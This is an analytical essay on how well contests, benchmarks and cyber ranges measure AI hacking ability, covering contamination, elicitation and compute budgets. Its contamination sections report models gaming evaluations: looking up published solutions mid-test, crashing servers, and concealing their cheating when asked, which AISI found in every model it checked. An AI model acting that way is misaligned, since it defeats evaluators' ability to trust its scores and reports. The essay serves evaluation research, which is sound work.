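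The attackers gained some access to the other side's machine in 28.3% of the 46 team performances. The defenders' rate of repairing at least one weakness was higher, at 54.3%, but it includes repairs that broke the service or came too late. Defenders made a repair and kept the service fully available in 23.9% of cases, and in 15.2% they also kept the opponent out throughout. The researchers found no significant difference between attack and either of these stricter measures of defence, and they present this as evidence against the view that AI favours attackers. With only 46 performances, though, they could have missed a fairly large difference. The researchers include staff of Alias Robotics, which makes the agent in the experiments, and they end by urging defenders to adopt open-source AI security tools of the kind the company develops.

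The experiments are mainly of historical interest now. Twelve of the 23 matches were draws, and the most common result was that neither side captured anything. Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, some of whom worked on both projects, found a similar weakness that year. Models scored about 70% on security knowledge tests but only 20–40% in attack-defence games.

More recent results suggest that the ability to avoid detection may not improve in step with the other skills. Irregular has a suite of small, separate tasks in three areas: simulated network attacks, finding and exploiting flaws, and evasion. GPT-6 Astra succeeded every time in the first two areas but scored 52% on evasion, where the older GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 51%. Jeopardy contests rarely test evasion, since being detectable doesn't affect a player's score.

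Whether a break-in turns into harm depends a good deal on the victim. *Water sector passes, government sector fails* (Starks, August 2026) describes simulated attacks by the US cybersecurity agency CISA on two organisations. The agency's testers got into both. The water facility quickly detected them and shut them out, while the government organisation failed to act on its alerts. Two cases are too few to generalise from, but the same initial success led to quite different outcomes.

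### The AI Security Institute's ranges

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has moved further from contest problems than most evaluators. It builds cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for practising or testing attacks. One of them, The Last Ones, represents a small company's network. An attack on it takes 32 steps, and the institute estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) groups the steps into nine milestones.

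In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish The Last Ones, succeeding in three of ten attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. On average it completed 22 of the 32 steps. It failed on another range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an industrial control system, but it got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part. The failure is therefore weak evidence about its skill with industrial systems, which the range was built to test. AISI added that both ranges were easier than many real targets, since they had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a newer version of Mythos later completed The Last Ones six times out of ten and Cooling Tower three times.

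AISI then built a harder range called Zero Energy, which simulated the network of a fictional company doing sensitive research. Unlike earlier ranges, it had no weak route deliberately left for the model to find. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. The models' only goal was to gain administrative control of the research part of the network, and they received no advice on how to do it.

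AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) gives the counts as 12 out of 12 runs for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, against 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. AISI had spent five months designing, building and securing the range, and its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that they had expected it "to hold for a lot longer."

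The conditions of the test matter for how far the result carries:

- AISI switched off the safeguards that OpenAI applies in public use.
- The range had automated protection but no security team, human or AI, to respond to an intrusion.
- A setup error let the models reach internal services that they should have had to break into other machines to reach. They still had no login details.
- The network was small, with no cloud services and no real users, which is unusual for a company today.

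These come mostly from the fuller account in Zorz's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), which also mentions that one standard Windows protection was off because it didn't work well in the simulation. However, better scaffolding, a larger budget or a human guide might have improved the results, and AISI treats the results as "a floor, not a ceiling", as quoted in Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

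This test included much of what Include Security thought was missing from contests. The models had to choose their own route through a whole network and keep going for many hours without a flag to confirm each step. They formed hypotheses, tested them and built tools, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before. One of OpenAI's criteria for its "Critical" level of hacking ability is that a model can devise and carry out new attacks on well-protected targets from only a high-level goal. AISI says its result supports that rating for both models. The third premise is therefore much stronger than it was in 2025. The main gap is that, because of its setup, the test provides no evidence about whether the models could stay hidden from a competent security team or do lasting damage on a live network.

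### From ability to added danger

An agent that can carry out an attack adds to the danger only if it gives attackers something they lacked and defenders don't gain as much from the same technology. Contest scores don't measure what either side gains.

In September 2026 software makers were issuing security fixes at record rates, yet nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks. Two months later the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks assisted by AI. According to *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), the agency stressed that the attacks exploited old weaknesses. The attackers used free hacking frameworks with cheap open models or illegally resold access to better ones. These tools made them faster, cheaper and more persistent, but the attacks were easy to detect, and organisations could have prevented nearly all of them by following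 standard advice.

So the extra danger that the NCSC observed came from volume. It had more to do with price and availability, and little to do with the hardest problem an agent can solve, which decides the top places in a contest. Contest results from a company's best private model may overstate what criminals can do at the time, though the delay before they can do the same seems to be short. AISI found that GLM-5.2, an open model that anyone can download, performed about as well on a set of narrow security tasks as the best models released four months before it.

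Defenders can use the same models, and Sperisen and colleagues point out that tests that cover only attack leave this out. Dave Chismon of the NCSC expects attackers to benefit more for now, because automated defence isn't mature enough for organisations to rely on.

### Whether the contests of 2025 foretold the ranges of 2026

The missing links in the argument would matter less if contest results had what testers call predictive validity, meaning that they predicted performance in more realistic tests. An employer can use an exam that barely resembles the job, as long as people who do well on it also do well in the job.

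Contest results from 2025 are ambiguous. In March, the best agents solved 19 of 20 problems in AI vs. Humans. In April, Claude solved none in two contests for experts. Someone might have concluded from the first result that a model would break into a whole company network within months, or from the second that this was years away. A model first completed The Last Ones about a year later. Contest and range scores both rose throughout, but so did almost every measure of AI ability, and any of them would have "predicted" the range results just as loosely. AISI had far better information than a contest scoreboard and still misjudged how long Zero Energy would remain unsolved.

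Comparing models tested at around the same time is more informative. On AISI's expert-level tasks, which resemble contest problems, GPT-5.5 scored 71.4%, Mythos Preview 68.6%, GPT-5.4 52.4% and Opus 4.7 48.6%, according to dig.watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. At that point, only the two highest scorers had completed the range The Last Ones, GPT-5.5 in two of ten attempts and Mythos Preview in three. But if all four models had a fair try at the range, a random guess at which two would complete it would have been right one time in six.

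Later in the year the small tasks became less useful. GPT-5.6 Sol had already scored 94% on Irregular's simulated network attacks and 85% on finding and exploiting flaws, which left GPT-6 Astra little room to do better. On Zero Energy, one of the two models succeeded every time and the other never did. Irregular's more realistic suite, which uses real software and hardware with no planted flaws, also separated them, with GPT-6 Astra solving 86 of 226 tasks and GPT-5.6 Sol solving 34. Difficulty was hard to judge in advance even in this suite, where GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the tasks Irregular had classed as hard but only 30% of those it had classed as medium.

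To test predictive validity properly, researchers would run the same agents, with the same models and scaffolds, in a contest and then in a realistic range, and publish their predictions before the range results came in. They would need more than four agents, of widely varying ability, including some that fail. If five of ten agents completed the range, a random guess would have a 1 in 252 chance of naming the right five. The range would need active defenders, because otherwise the test would show only that contests predict success on undefended networks. The contest scores would also have to predict better than simpler information, such as each model's release date. At $168 for a typical run, the agents would cost far less than building a range that lasts long enough to be worth using.

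### Contests as an early warning

Someone who accepts all of these objections could still defend contests as an early warning. For that purpose, contests would have to reveal a danger before the damage is done, without constant false alarms, but they wouldn't have to measure how large the danger is.

The events of 2025 and 2026 give this defence some support. Agents were finishing among the better human teams by March 2025, about a year and a half before the NCSC noticed the rise in AI-assisted attacks. The agents in those contests were also quick and tireless on familiar kinds of problem and weak on the hardest ones, which is roughly how the NCSC describes the attacks. The contests were arguably a better warning of large numbers of low-effort attacks than of what happened on Zero Energy. This is only one instance, though, and nobody had written the forecast down beforehand.

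Contest scores can also fail to reveal a growing danger. ARTEMIS did far better than a simpler agent on a real network but scored almost no higher on contest problems, so anyone watching only the contest score would have missed the improvement. A contest that agents have mastered can't reveal further improvement either. At BSidesSF 2026, 16 teams solved every problem, and the top ten had fully automated their work, according to Include Security. Harder contests for experts could still show progress. Include Security judged in 2026 that AI could not solve most problems at DEF CON or hxp by itself, although it could apparently solve hxp's cryptography problems by the end of 2025.

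An agency that wanted a warning of dangerous skills would watch for first solves in the hardest contests and respond to each one by giving the model a more expensive test that includes defenders. It could not safely skip that test just because there were no such solves, since a low score is weak evidence that a model is safe.

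## Contamination by problems already published

A first solve in a hard contest is a useful warning only if the model worked out the answer. It might instead have known the solution already or found it somewhere. This can happen in four ways, and new problems don't stop all of them:

- The solution may be in the model's training data. A new contest rules this out, because its problems didn't exist when the training ended.
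- The agent may find the solution online during the test. A new contest makes this harder, but players can post answers while a long contest is still running.
- The developer may have trained the model on many closely similar problems. New problems are no protection here, since organisers reuse ideas.
- Teams may share flags during the event. Again, new problems don't help, and a benchmark has no rival teams to share with in the first place.

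### What memorised answers add to a score

Suppose a model has memorised the answers to a share $c$ of the problems and can solve a share $p$ of the rest by itself. Its score is then

$$S=c+(1-c)\,p$$

If a model has memorised a fifth of the problems ($c=0.2$) and solves half of the rest ($p=0.5$), it scores 0.6. If the memorised problems are about as hard as the others, it would have scored 0.5 without memorisation, which has therefore added ten percentage points. The amount added is $c(1-p)$, which shrinks as the model gets better. At $p=0.95$, memorising the same fifth adds only one point, so contamination matters most for weak and middling models.

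If the share $c$ were known, the real rate could be calculated from the score $S$ as $(S-c)/(1-c)$. A score of 0.6 would mean a real rate of 0.5 if $c$ is 0.2, but only 0.33 if $c$ is 0.4. Outsiders rarely know $c$ because they can't see the training data. Even a full list of the data wouldn't reveal it, because a model can be trained on a write-up and retain nothing, or retain only the one idea that makes the problem easy. The formula doesn't account for problems a model partly remembers. Because $c$ also differs between models, two models with the same score may not have the same skill.

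### Old problems and new ones

One way to estimate $c$ is to test the same agents on problems from before and after their training ended. Lee, Bae and Yun (2026) did this in *CTFusion* with GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, each in two scaffolds. The 180 old problems came from NYU CTF Bench and dated from 2017 to 2023. The new ones came from five contests in 2025 that the agents entered live. On average, the agents solved 14.4% of the old problems and 6.3% of the new ones, with up to three attempts at each. Every pairing of model and scaffold did better on the old set.

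If the two sets were equally hard, the formula would put $c$ at about 9%. But the old problems may have been easier. Lee and colleagues compared difficulty using CTFtime's contest weights, which were broadly similar, but each weight rates a whole event and is a poor guide to the difficulty of single problems. The live results also rest on few solves, since the percentages work out to between 9 and 17 of 176 problems for each pairing.

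They also told two of the models not to use "any pre-trained knowledge" of the assignment, which cut the solve rate on old problems from 13.6% to 9.7%. They read the drop as a sign of contamination. This is weak evidence, because a model can't forget its training when told to, and one that took the instruction literally might also have avoided using ordinary knowledge of security.

In *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?*, Milner, Shao and colleagues (2026) looked for memorised answers more directly. They ran six recent models on 240 old problems and traced where each of 1,056 correct flags came from. In one InterCode-CTF run, the agent could not download the program it was meant to examine, but it called the problem "well-known" and produced the right flag anyway. The researchers found only nine flags recalled this way, less than 1% of the total.

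$c$ could still have been 1% or higher. A model that remembered how a problem worked and then carried out the attack would look the same in the logs as one that had figured it out. The audit therefore misses most of what memory could contribute, while the comparison of old and new problems counts anything that helps models do better on the old ones, including lower difficulty. The two studies also used different models, and neither establishes what $c$ is.

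### Looking up answers during the test

Looking up an answer leaves a record, so it is easier to detect than recalling one from memory. In late 2025 CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, searched its test logs and found that GPT-5 and the older o3 had solved Cybench problems using write-ups posted online. GPT-5 downloaded one and searched it for "HTB", which is how Hack The Box flags begin. In another case, agents found a flag that someone had accidentally left in a configuration file. Solutions found online seemed rare. Hamin and Edelman, writing for CAISI, estimated that they appeared in at least 0.3% of the agency's Cybench logs.

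The security company Dreadnode found a much higher rate in July 2026. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues (2026) gave 22 models web-search tools and 23 of the Cybench problems. When the instructions didn't forbid looking up answers, the models solved 41.5% of the problems, but 37.1% of those solves involved what the researchers call cheating, mostly searching online for solutions. Excluding those solves, the models solved 26.1% of the problems.

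Much of the difference between Dreadnode's figure and CAISI's comes from their methods. Dreadnode calculated its percentage from successful runs instead of all runs. It also counted a search as cheating if the query named the contest, even if the agent found nothing useful.

GPT-5.4 got only two of its ten flags cleanly, so the researchers describe its score as inflated fivefold. But two clean solves understates what the model could do. When the prompt told it not to look up answers, it solved 11 problems, nine of them cleanly. Claude Opus 4.8 went from eight clean solves to 20. The models often seem to have looked up answers they could have worked out.

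Across all 22 models, the strictest instruction raised the clean rate to 34.4%. On that comparison, the original 41.5% overstated their ability by about seven points rather than fifteen. Each model attempted each problem only once per instruction, so each model's individual results are noisy. Because the problems date from 2022 to 2024, some solves counted as clean may still have relied on memory.

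A ban on searching makes the test less realistic because, as Lee and colleagues point out, human players look up techniques all the time, and so would a real attacker. When they added web search to one scaffold, its solve rate on NYU CTF Bench rose from 12.59% to 24.07%. Some of that gain may have come from useful research, but the logs contained 63 cases of copied flags and eight of borrowed write-ups. In one run the agent printed the flag it needed after installing the benchmark's own software package, which contained every flag and has no equivalent on a real company's network.

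Testers can't rely on models to report this behaviour. AISI found that every model it checked tried to cheat in its cybersecurity tests, and that the models often didn't admit it when asked. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives rates from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, counting guessing and attacks on the test system as well as searches. A person or another model therefore has to read the logs. Kouremetis and colleagues checked the published reports of the seven companies whose models they tested. Four included hacking tests, and none mentioned checking those results for cheating.

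Careless packaging can also leave a flag within an agent's reach. In the audit by Milner and colleagues, agents obtained 16.2% of the correct flags, and 31% of those on Cybench, without an attack or sound reasoning. In 151 cases the flag was exposed in the test environment, while only 17 involved recall or an online search. A new contest would have the same problem if its organisers left a flag exposed.

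### Cybench scores in 2026

In April 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview had solved every Cybench problem it was given, in all ten attempts at each. The company ran 35 of the 40 problems because of limits in its infrastructure. It considers the benchmark "no longer sufficiently informative" about the best models, and now puts more weight on finding and exploiting flaws in real software. (It had also discovered that its grading had marked some correct answers wrong in earlier tests, so errors in these scores don't all run upwards.)

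Nobody outside Anthropic can say how much of that perfect score came from memory. This hardly matters for judging Mythos Preview, because Anthropic also reports that the model found previously unknown flaws in real programs, which it could not have memorised. Saturation is the bigger problem. According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* (June 2026), nearly saturated benchmarks helped to hide how much better Mythos Preview was than GPT-5.5 at developing exploits. The summary of a later Anthropic report on Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 highlights other tests, such as one on attacking the Firefox browser.

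Contamination can't explain every odd result on Cybench. Milner and colleagues tested six models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, and found a median solve rate of only 36%. The problems were as old and as public as in Anthropic's test, but the researchers stopped each attempt once it had cost $3, and at least one agent couldn't connect to its target.

### Training on old contests

Developers can also deliberately train models on old contest problems. Milner and colleagues describe CTF-Dojo, a 2025 project that automatically packaged 658 public problems so that agents could attempt them. Its developers trained models on 486 runs that ended in a correct flag, which raised scores by up to 11.6 percentage points. Sanz-Gómez and colleagues describe NYU CTF Bench as material for both training and testing. At least one company now sells practice targets for AI training.

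There is a good argument that training on published problems builds real skill. Human teams also study past problems, and nobody disqualifies them for it. If a model learns from old problems to recognise a weak cipher, and then breaks that cipher in a new program, it has become better at breaking ciphers. A test for dangerous capabilities should count that improvement however the model learned it, because excluding practised models would leave out the ones most worth watching.

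The opposing argument is that practice on contest problems can raise a model's score faster than its skill. A model can learn patterns common in these problems, such as where the flag usually sits, and score higher without becoming much more dangerous. If one company trains heavily on contest problems and another doesn't, their models' ranks will also exaggerate the difference in their ability to attack a real network.

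The way CTF-Dojo selected its runs lends some support to this worry. It checked only that each run ended in the right flag, and Milner and colleagues object that nobody examined how the agent got there. If a sizeable share of those flags came from shortcuts, as they found in their own audit, the training would partly teach models to take shortcuts.

An 11.6-point gain is consistent with either argument. Which one is right depends on whether the gains carry over to other kinds of task. A developer could test a model before and after such training, both on new contest problems and on something different, such as a cyber range. If both scores rose, the training would have built a skill worth measuring. If only the contest score rose, contests would have become a worse measure, and using newer problems would not fix that.

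### The false flags at picoCTF

picoCTF's 2026 contest lasted ten days and had 14,286 participants. Kearns, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Skill or Shortcut?*, who work at the university that runs it, report that some participants let AI agents submit flags without checking them. Several wrote to the organisers to explain what had happened. Their agents had gone to outside websites and code repositories that claimed to hold the contest's flags, copied strings that someone had made up, and submitted them as answers. Some of the participants were appealing against disqualification and said they hadn't meant to cheat. Others wanted the organisers to get the sites taken down.

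The researchers call this finding preliminary. It is based on submission logs from some participants and on what those participants said happened, and people appealing a disqualification have a reason to blame the software. The researchers don't say who posted the false flags, or why.

Still, the episode shows that new problems give a contest only limited protection. The agents searched for answers anyway, and failed only because the answers they found were false. If someone had posted real flags, the scoring site would have accepted them and the scoreboard would have recorded ordinary solves. Organisers could also plant false flags themselves to catch teams that submit copied answers.

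The timing of solves sometimes reveals a leak. Kearns and colleagues write that in past years, leaked solutions produced late bursts of solves among lower-ranked teams. In 2026, solving sped up from the opening minutes and scores bunched together at the top, so they conclude that leaks don't explain the change. This evidence is convincing for the contest as a whole, but it would not reveal two teams swapping a few flags.

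### Private, hidden and renewed problems

The obvious remedy is to keep the problems secret. BB Arena's *Which AI models can find and prove real vulnerabilities?* (2026) reports results on 100 private targets, of which the best model, Claude Opus 5, had solved 22 by late November. These targets may just be harder than public ones, so the low score alone doesn't show that public benchmarks are contaminated. An agent gets no source code or hints and must complete four stages to solve a target. BB Arena also sells targets for AI training. It says that models can't have trained on the ones in its test, but outsiders can't check how similar the two sets are.

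Keeping problems secret has other limits. Testing a commercial model usually means sending the problems to the company that runs it. A private test can also be badly built. Hamin and Edelman report that in 4.8% of the logs from CAISI's partly private set of tasks about known software flaws, a model succeeded by crashing the server instead of using the intended flaw. That is 16 times the rate at which models looked up solutions on the public Cybench.

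Organizers can compromise by publishing some problems and hiding the rest. AgentCTF, a 2026 contest for AI agents, scored each entrant on ten public tasks and ten hidden ones. Berkeley RDI Center's *AgentCTF × AgentXploit* (2026) gives the public score and the average over all 20 tasks for each of the top five teams. A team's hidden score is therefore twice its overall average minus its public score.

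| Team | Public tasks | Hidden tasks | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberForge | 4.8 | 3.9 | 4.35 |
| Lyraix AI | 4.2 | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| DeoGaze | 4.9 | 3.1 | 4.0 |
| SafeAI | 3.8 | 3.5 | 3.65 |
| Hestia | 4.5 | 2.7 | 3.6 |

DeoGaze had the best public score of the five but came fourth on the hidden tasks, which Lyraix AI won. It's more likely that some teams had tuned their agents to the public tasks than that the hidden tasks were simply harder, because harder tasks should have lowered all five teams' scores, and Lyraix AI's didn't drop at all. Teams couldn't submit their own models, so most of the tuning was probably in the scaffold. With ten tasks in each half, though, one or two lucky results could account for part of the difference. The models may also have read about the flaws used in the hidden tasks during training, because the organisers built all the tasks from publicly disclosed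 flaws.

The remaining option is to keep replacing the problems. *Cybench* was designed to grow as its developers added new ones, but in 2026 testers were still using the original 40 or a subset of them. Lee and colleagues propose using live contests instead, and wrote software to make this practical. Entering every agent as a separate team would crowd the scoreboard, while a shared account would show each agent what the others had solved. Their program sits between the agents and the contest, shows each agent only its own progress, and passes only the first correct flag for each problem on to the contest. It works with CTFd, the platform used by at least 45 of the 192 online contests that CTFtime listed for January to August 2025.

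A live contest is free of contamination only while it runs. Researchers can't rerun it under the same conditions for a model released three months later, because by then players have published their write-ups. NIST, the agency that houses CAISI, suggests that benchmark developers share solutions only on request. Contest organisers could do this with their own solutions, but they would have trouble stopping hundreds of teams from posting theirs, and many people learn from the write-ups.

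Contamination has already affected Cybench. When the benchmark appeared in 2024, nearly all the problems that models solved were newer than the models' training data, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet the main exception, but two years later agents were downloading the answers.

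## Elicitation and how far a score falls short of a model's ability

Weak elicitation makes a model look less capable than it is, the opposite of what contamination does. An agent that has no debugger, or finds the flag on its last permitted turn and can't submit it, scores zero on a problem the same model might solve in a better set-up.

For judging danger, the relevant ability of a model $m$ is the best score it would get under any set-up $e$, where a set-up includes the scaffold, the tools, the budget and the number of attempts:

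$$A(m)=\max_{e} S(m,e)$$

Testers try only a few set-ups, so the best score they find is a lower bound on $A(m)$, as long as the solves are honest and the test has enough problems for luck to average out. A solve shows that the model can do the task at least some of the time, but a failure may be due to the model or the tester. Testers can't tell from the bound how far below $A(m)$ it lies, and two well-known cases suggest that the gap can be large.

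### Two scores that rose

In 2024 Meta published CyberSecEval 2, a set of security tests for language models. One part concerned memory corruption, a flaw that lets an input overwrite memory it should not reach. The model received the source code of a small program and had to reply with an input that would crash the program. It had one attempt and could not run the program or write out its reasoning. The top score was 24%, and Meta concluded that current models were unlikely to disrupt hacking.

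Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's Project Zero, attributed the low scores to the set-up. Their system, Naptime, gave models a code browser, a debugger and a way to run Python scripts, and allowed up to 20 attempts of up to 16 steps each. The top score rose to 76%.

Better elicitation explains only part of that rise. The table gives GPT-4 Turbo's scores before and after Glazunov and Brand removed an unintended shortcut that made some of the programs easy to crash.

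| Set-up | Original problems | Shortcut removed |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's prompt, one attempt | 16% | 12% |
| With better crash detection, one attempt | 32% | 26% |
| With better crash detection, 20 attempts | 42% | 32% |
| Naptime, one attempt | 36% | 32% |
| Naptime, 20 attempts | 76% | 55% |

Better crash detection, which changed only the marking, doubled the score on the original problems. With that change in place, Naptime's tools added four points on a single attempt, 20 attempts without the tools added ten, and the tools and 20 attempts together added 44. Neither of the OpenAI models in this comparison had scored 24% in Meta's paper, so the famous rise from 24% to 76% probably compares two different models. In a fairer comparison, with the shortcut removed and the same crash detection on both sides, elicitation roughly doubled GPT-4 Turbo's score, from 26% to 55%.

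On a related set of tests about programs that write past the end of a block of memory, GPT-4 Turbo's score rose from 5% to 71% with a single Naptime attempt. The weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo gained almost nothing, scoring 19% with 20 attempts at Meta's prompt and 21% with 20 attempts in Naptime. Glazunov and Brand also raised Gemini 1.5 Flash's score from 26% to 72% by adding one sentence telling it to find a flaw and exploit it.

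The other case is InterCode-CTF, the benchmark of school-level problems. Petrov and Volkov write that GPT-4o's score went from 40% to 92% after five weeks of work. But the 40% was the older GPT-4's score on all 100 problems, 15 of which Turtayev and colleagues later dropped as unusable. In roughly the original agent, GPT-4o solved 26 of the remaining 85 with one attempt at each and 43 with ten. In the improved agent, it solved 79 with five. The gain for a single model was therefore larger than the one people usually quote.

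The improvements were all fairly simple. The original agent could take ten actions, kept only the last five in its history, and saw only 500 characters of each result. Turtayev and colleagues gave it 30 turns, its full history and longer results, and installed the tools the model had been trying to use. To check whether the model had memorised answers, they also told an agent to submit flags without solving the problems. It got nine right, seven of them on problems they judged straightforward. Memorisation could account for some of the 79 solves, but it should have helped the original agent too, so it doesn't explain much of the gain.

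### Many teams instead of one

Outsiders produced the higher score in both cases, which is the heart of Petrov and Volkov's argument for crowdsourcing. A single team of testers brings one set of habits and may overlook an easy improvement. If each of $k$ independent teams finds a good scaffold with probability $q$, the probability that at least one does is

$$1-(1-q)^k$$

With $q=0.3$ and seven teams, the number of agents in AI vs. Humans, this comes to 0.92. The organiser doesn't need to know in advance which team has the good idea, because the scoreboard will show it.

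The formula assumes that the teams fail independently, but teams that use the same models and tools don't. Suppose that half the time they share a flaw, such as a tool that can't handle the problem, and all fail. The other half of the time, each succeeds independently with probability 0.6. Each team's overall chance is still 0.3, but the chance that at least one of the seven succeeds falls to about 0.50, and adding more teams can't raise it above 0.50.

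In practice, teams' methods overlap. At AI vs. Humans, one entrant combined Claude Code with EnIGMA, a published hacking scaffold, and Palisade also entered Claude Code. In the classroom track of the CSAW contest for language models, Xi and colleagues found that students mostly preferred similar lightweight designs, with a few tools and a retry after failure, to complex multi-agent systems.

Three agents in AI vs. Humans each solved 19 of the 20 problems, though the effort behind them varied widely. Alias Robotics had spent about 500 hours developing CAI. The entrant who combined EnIGMA and Claude Code spent 17 hours, largely on prompts that stopped the model from guessing flags, made it inspect the problem before choosing a strategy, and steered it towards tools it could use easily. Palisade prompted off-the-shelf Claude Code to solve contest problems.

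This could mean that good elicitation had come to take little effort, or that the problems were too easy for the extra work to help. CAI's much larger lead at Cyber Apocalypse a week later doesn't show which explanation is right, because Palisade's agent couldn't connect to external machines. That was a basic scaffold failure, and fixing it would surely have taken much less than 500 hours.

### Four scaffolds and three models

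Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026) made a cleaner comparison in *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*. They ran agents on 17 problems that they and a security firm had written for a live 24-hour contest at William & Mary, a university in Virginia. The problems were new, which largely removes the worry about published solutions. Each agent combined one of four scaffolds with one of three Claude models. Two scaffolds, from New York University and the Cybench project, were built for hacking contests. The others were Claude Code and a proprietary security agent that had done well at Neurogrid, the contest for AI teams.

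Each agent had up to three attempts per problem, with a higher spending limit each time. The limits were $3, $5 and $10 for Sonnet 4.5, higher for Opus 4.1, which costs more to run, and lower for Haiku 3.5.

| Scaffold | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.1 | Haiku 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proprietary agent | 12 | 10 | 3 |
| Claude Code | 11 | 8 | 3 |
| NYU agent | 7 | 4 | 3 |
| Cybench agent | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Average share of the 17 problems | 49% | 35% | 15% |

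The best pairing, the proprietary agent with Sonnet 4.5, scored 4,900 of 7,700 points, which would have placed it second, behind the top human team. It cost $96.32 according to the paper's introduction and $95.32 according to the results section, and the itemised costs fit the lower figure. Tang and colleagues put its running time at roughly four hours, but their average times per problem add up to nearly 15 hours. The four-hour figure probably leaves out much of the time the agent spent on problems it failed to solve.

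The results suggest that the scaffold matters about as much as the model, although the paper concludes that the model is the dominant bottleneck. The gap in solve rate between the best and worst models was 34 percentage points, averaged over scaffolds, and the gap between the best and worst scaffolds was 37 points, averaged over models. An analysis of variance, which divides the variation among the twelve scores by source, attributes 42% to the model, 45% to the scaffold, and 13% to particular model-scaffold pairings and chance.

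Those shares depend on which models and scaffolds the researchers compared. Without Haiku 3.5, the scaffold accounts for 89% of the variation, but without the NYU and Cybench scaffolds, the model accounts for 97%. So there is no general figure for how much of a contest score is due to the model. A strong model can score poorly because of a bad scaffold. A good scaffold also can't make up for a weak model, which Glazunov and Brand had also found with GPT-3.5 Turbo.

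The two contest scaffolds did worse than general-purpose Claude Code because they restricted the model to custom commands it didn't know well or to a fixed set of tools. The NYU agent failed both web problems largely because its network tool couldn't hold an interactive session. Claude Code and the proprietary agent let the model type ordinary commands and install whatever it needed. The comparison isn't perfectly fair, since the proprietary agent's developers ran it themselves on a much more powerful computer. Tang and colleagues also tried six prompts with Claude Code and reported the best.

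The study also bears on crowdsourcing. Twelve agents tried the 17 problems. The best one solved 12, and the other 11 solved none that it had missed. All the agents used models from one company, so a more varied field might have done better, but this dependence on variety is the objection to the formula. Even the best agent's score understated its ability. It later solved two more problems with a few hints from a person, and one obstacle on one of them had been a firewall that blocked a file it needed.

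### What a larger budget buys

Testers can also get better results from a model by letting it work longer. Models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and developers charge by the token. A token budget therefore limits both how long an agent can work and how much that work costs.

Until late 2025, raising the budget seldom changed results much, because agents lost track of what they were doing or got stuck. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published with Irregular in March 2026, reports that newer models can make good use of 10 to 50 times the usual budget. The success rate grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of tokens $T$:

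$$S(T)\approx a+b\log_2 T$$

Each doubling of the token budget adds about the same number of percentage points, $b$. AISI gives the example of a model that solves 5% of tasks with two million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million, a gain of about 5.4 points for each of 4.6 doublings. The next 5.4 points would take another 50 million tokens, and the 5.4 points after that would take another 100 million.

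The cost is still modest. At AISI's limit of 50 million tokens, a run cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. At that average, five attempts at each of 60 contest problems would cost around $3,000, a large expense for a student team but a small one for a government. The model solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the limit was raised from ten million to 50 million tokens, so a tester who stopped at ten million would have recorded those tasks as beyond the model.

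*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* reports that all ten models tested on 71 capture-the-flag problems were still improving at the limit of 50 million tokens. The definition of improving was lenient: a gain of at least one percentage point for a tenfold increase in tokens. Even so, all ten scores were lower bounds on the models' ability in practice as well as in theory.

A tight token limit lowers scores most on long tasks, because the number of tokens an agent needs grows with the time a skilled person would take. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, an agent needs millions of tokens for an hour-long task, and no model completed the range The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million. AISI measures time horizon strictly, as the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time rather than half the time. Raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens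 increased the best models' estimated time horizon from about two hours to about 14.

AISI still uses the 2.5 million limit for some purposes. It explains that without the limit, models succeed so often on its short tasks that it can't calculate a time horizon. The low limit and a simple scaffold make models comparable with each other, but they understate what every model can do. A tester who wants to know how dangerous a model could be has to use a higher limit and a more capable scaffold.

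Using more computing power when running a model can only partly make up for a lack of ability. On The Last Ones, the older Sonnet 4.5 stopped improving well short of the end, apparently because it had reached the limit of its ability. A plateau like this is much better evidence of inability than a single low score, though a clumsy scaffold can also cause one. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* estimates that a model trained with a tenth of the computing power needs about 25 times as much at the time of use to compensate. It needs even more on long, hard tasks, where larger models get more out of each token.

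Extra money may also help attackers more than defenders. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) compares Cybench with a test of defensive work, in which agents investigate signs of an intrusion. Higher spending raised scores on Cybench by letting agents explore more and giving them more chances to recover from mistakes. It didn't meaningfully improve scores on the defensive test, where the top scorer, Claude Opus 4.8, spent less than some agents that did worse. One defensive test is weak evidence for a general rule, but the result is a reason not to assume that the curves for attack also apply to defense.

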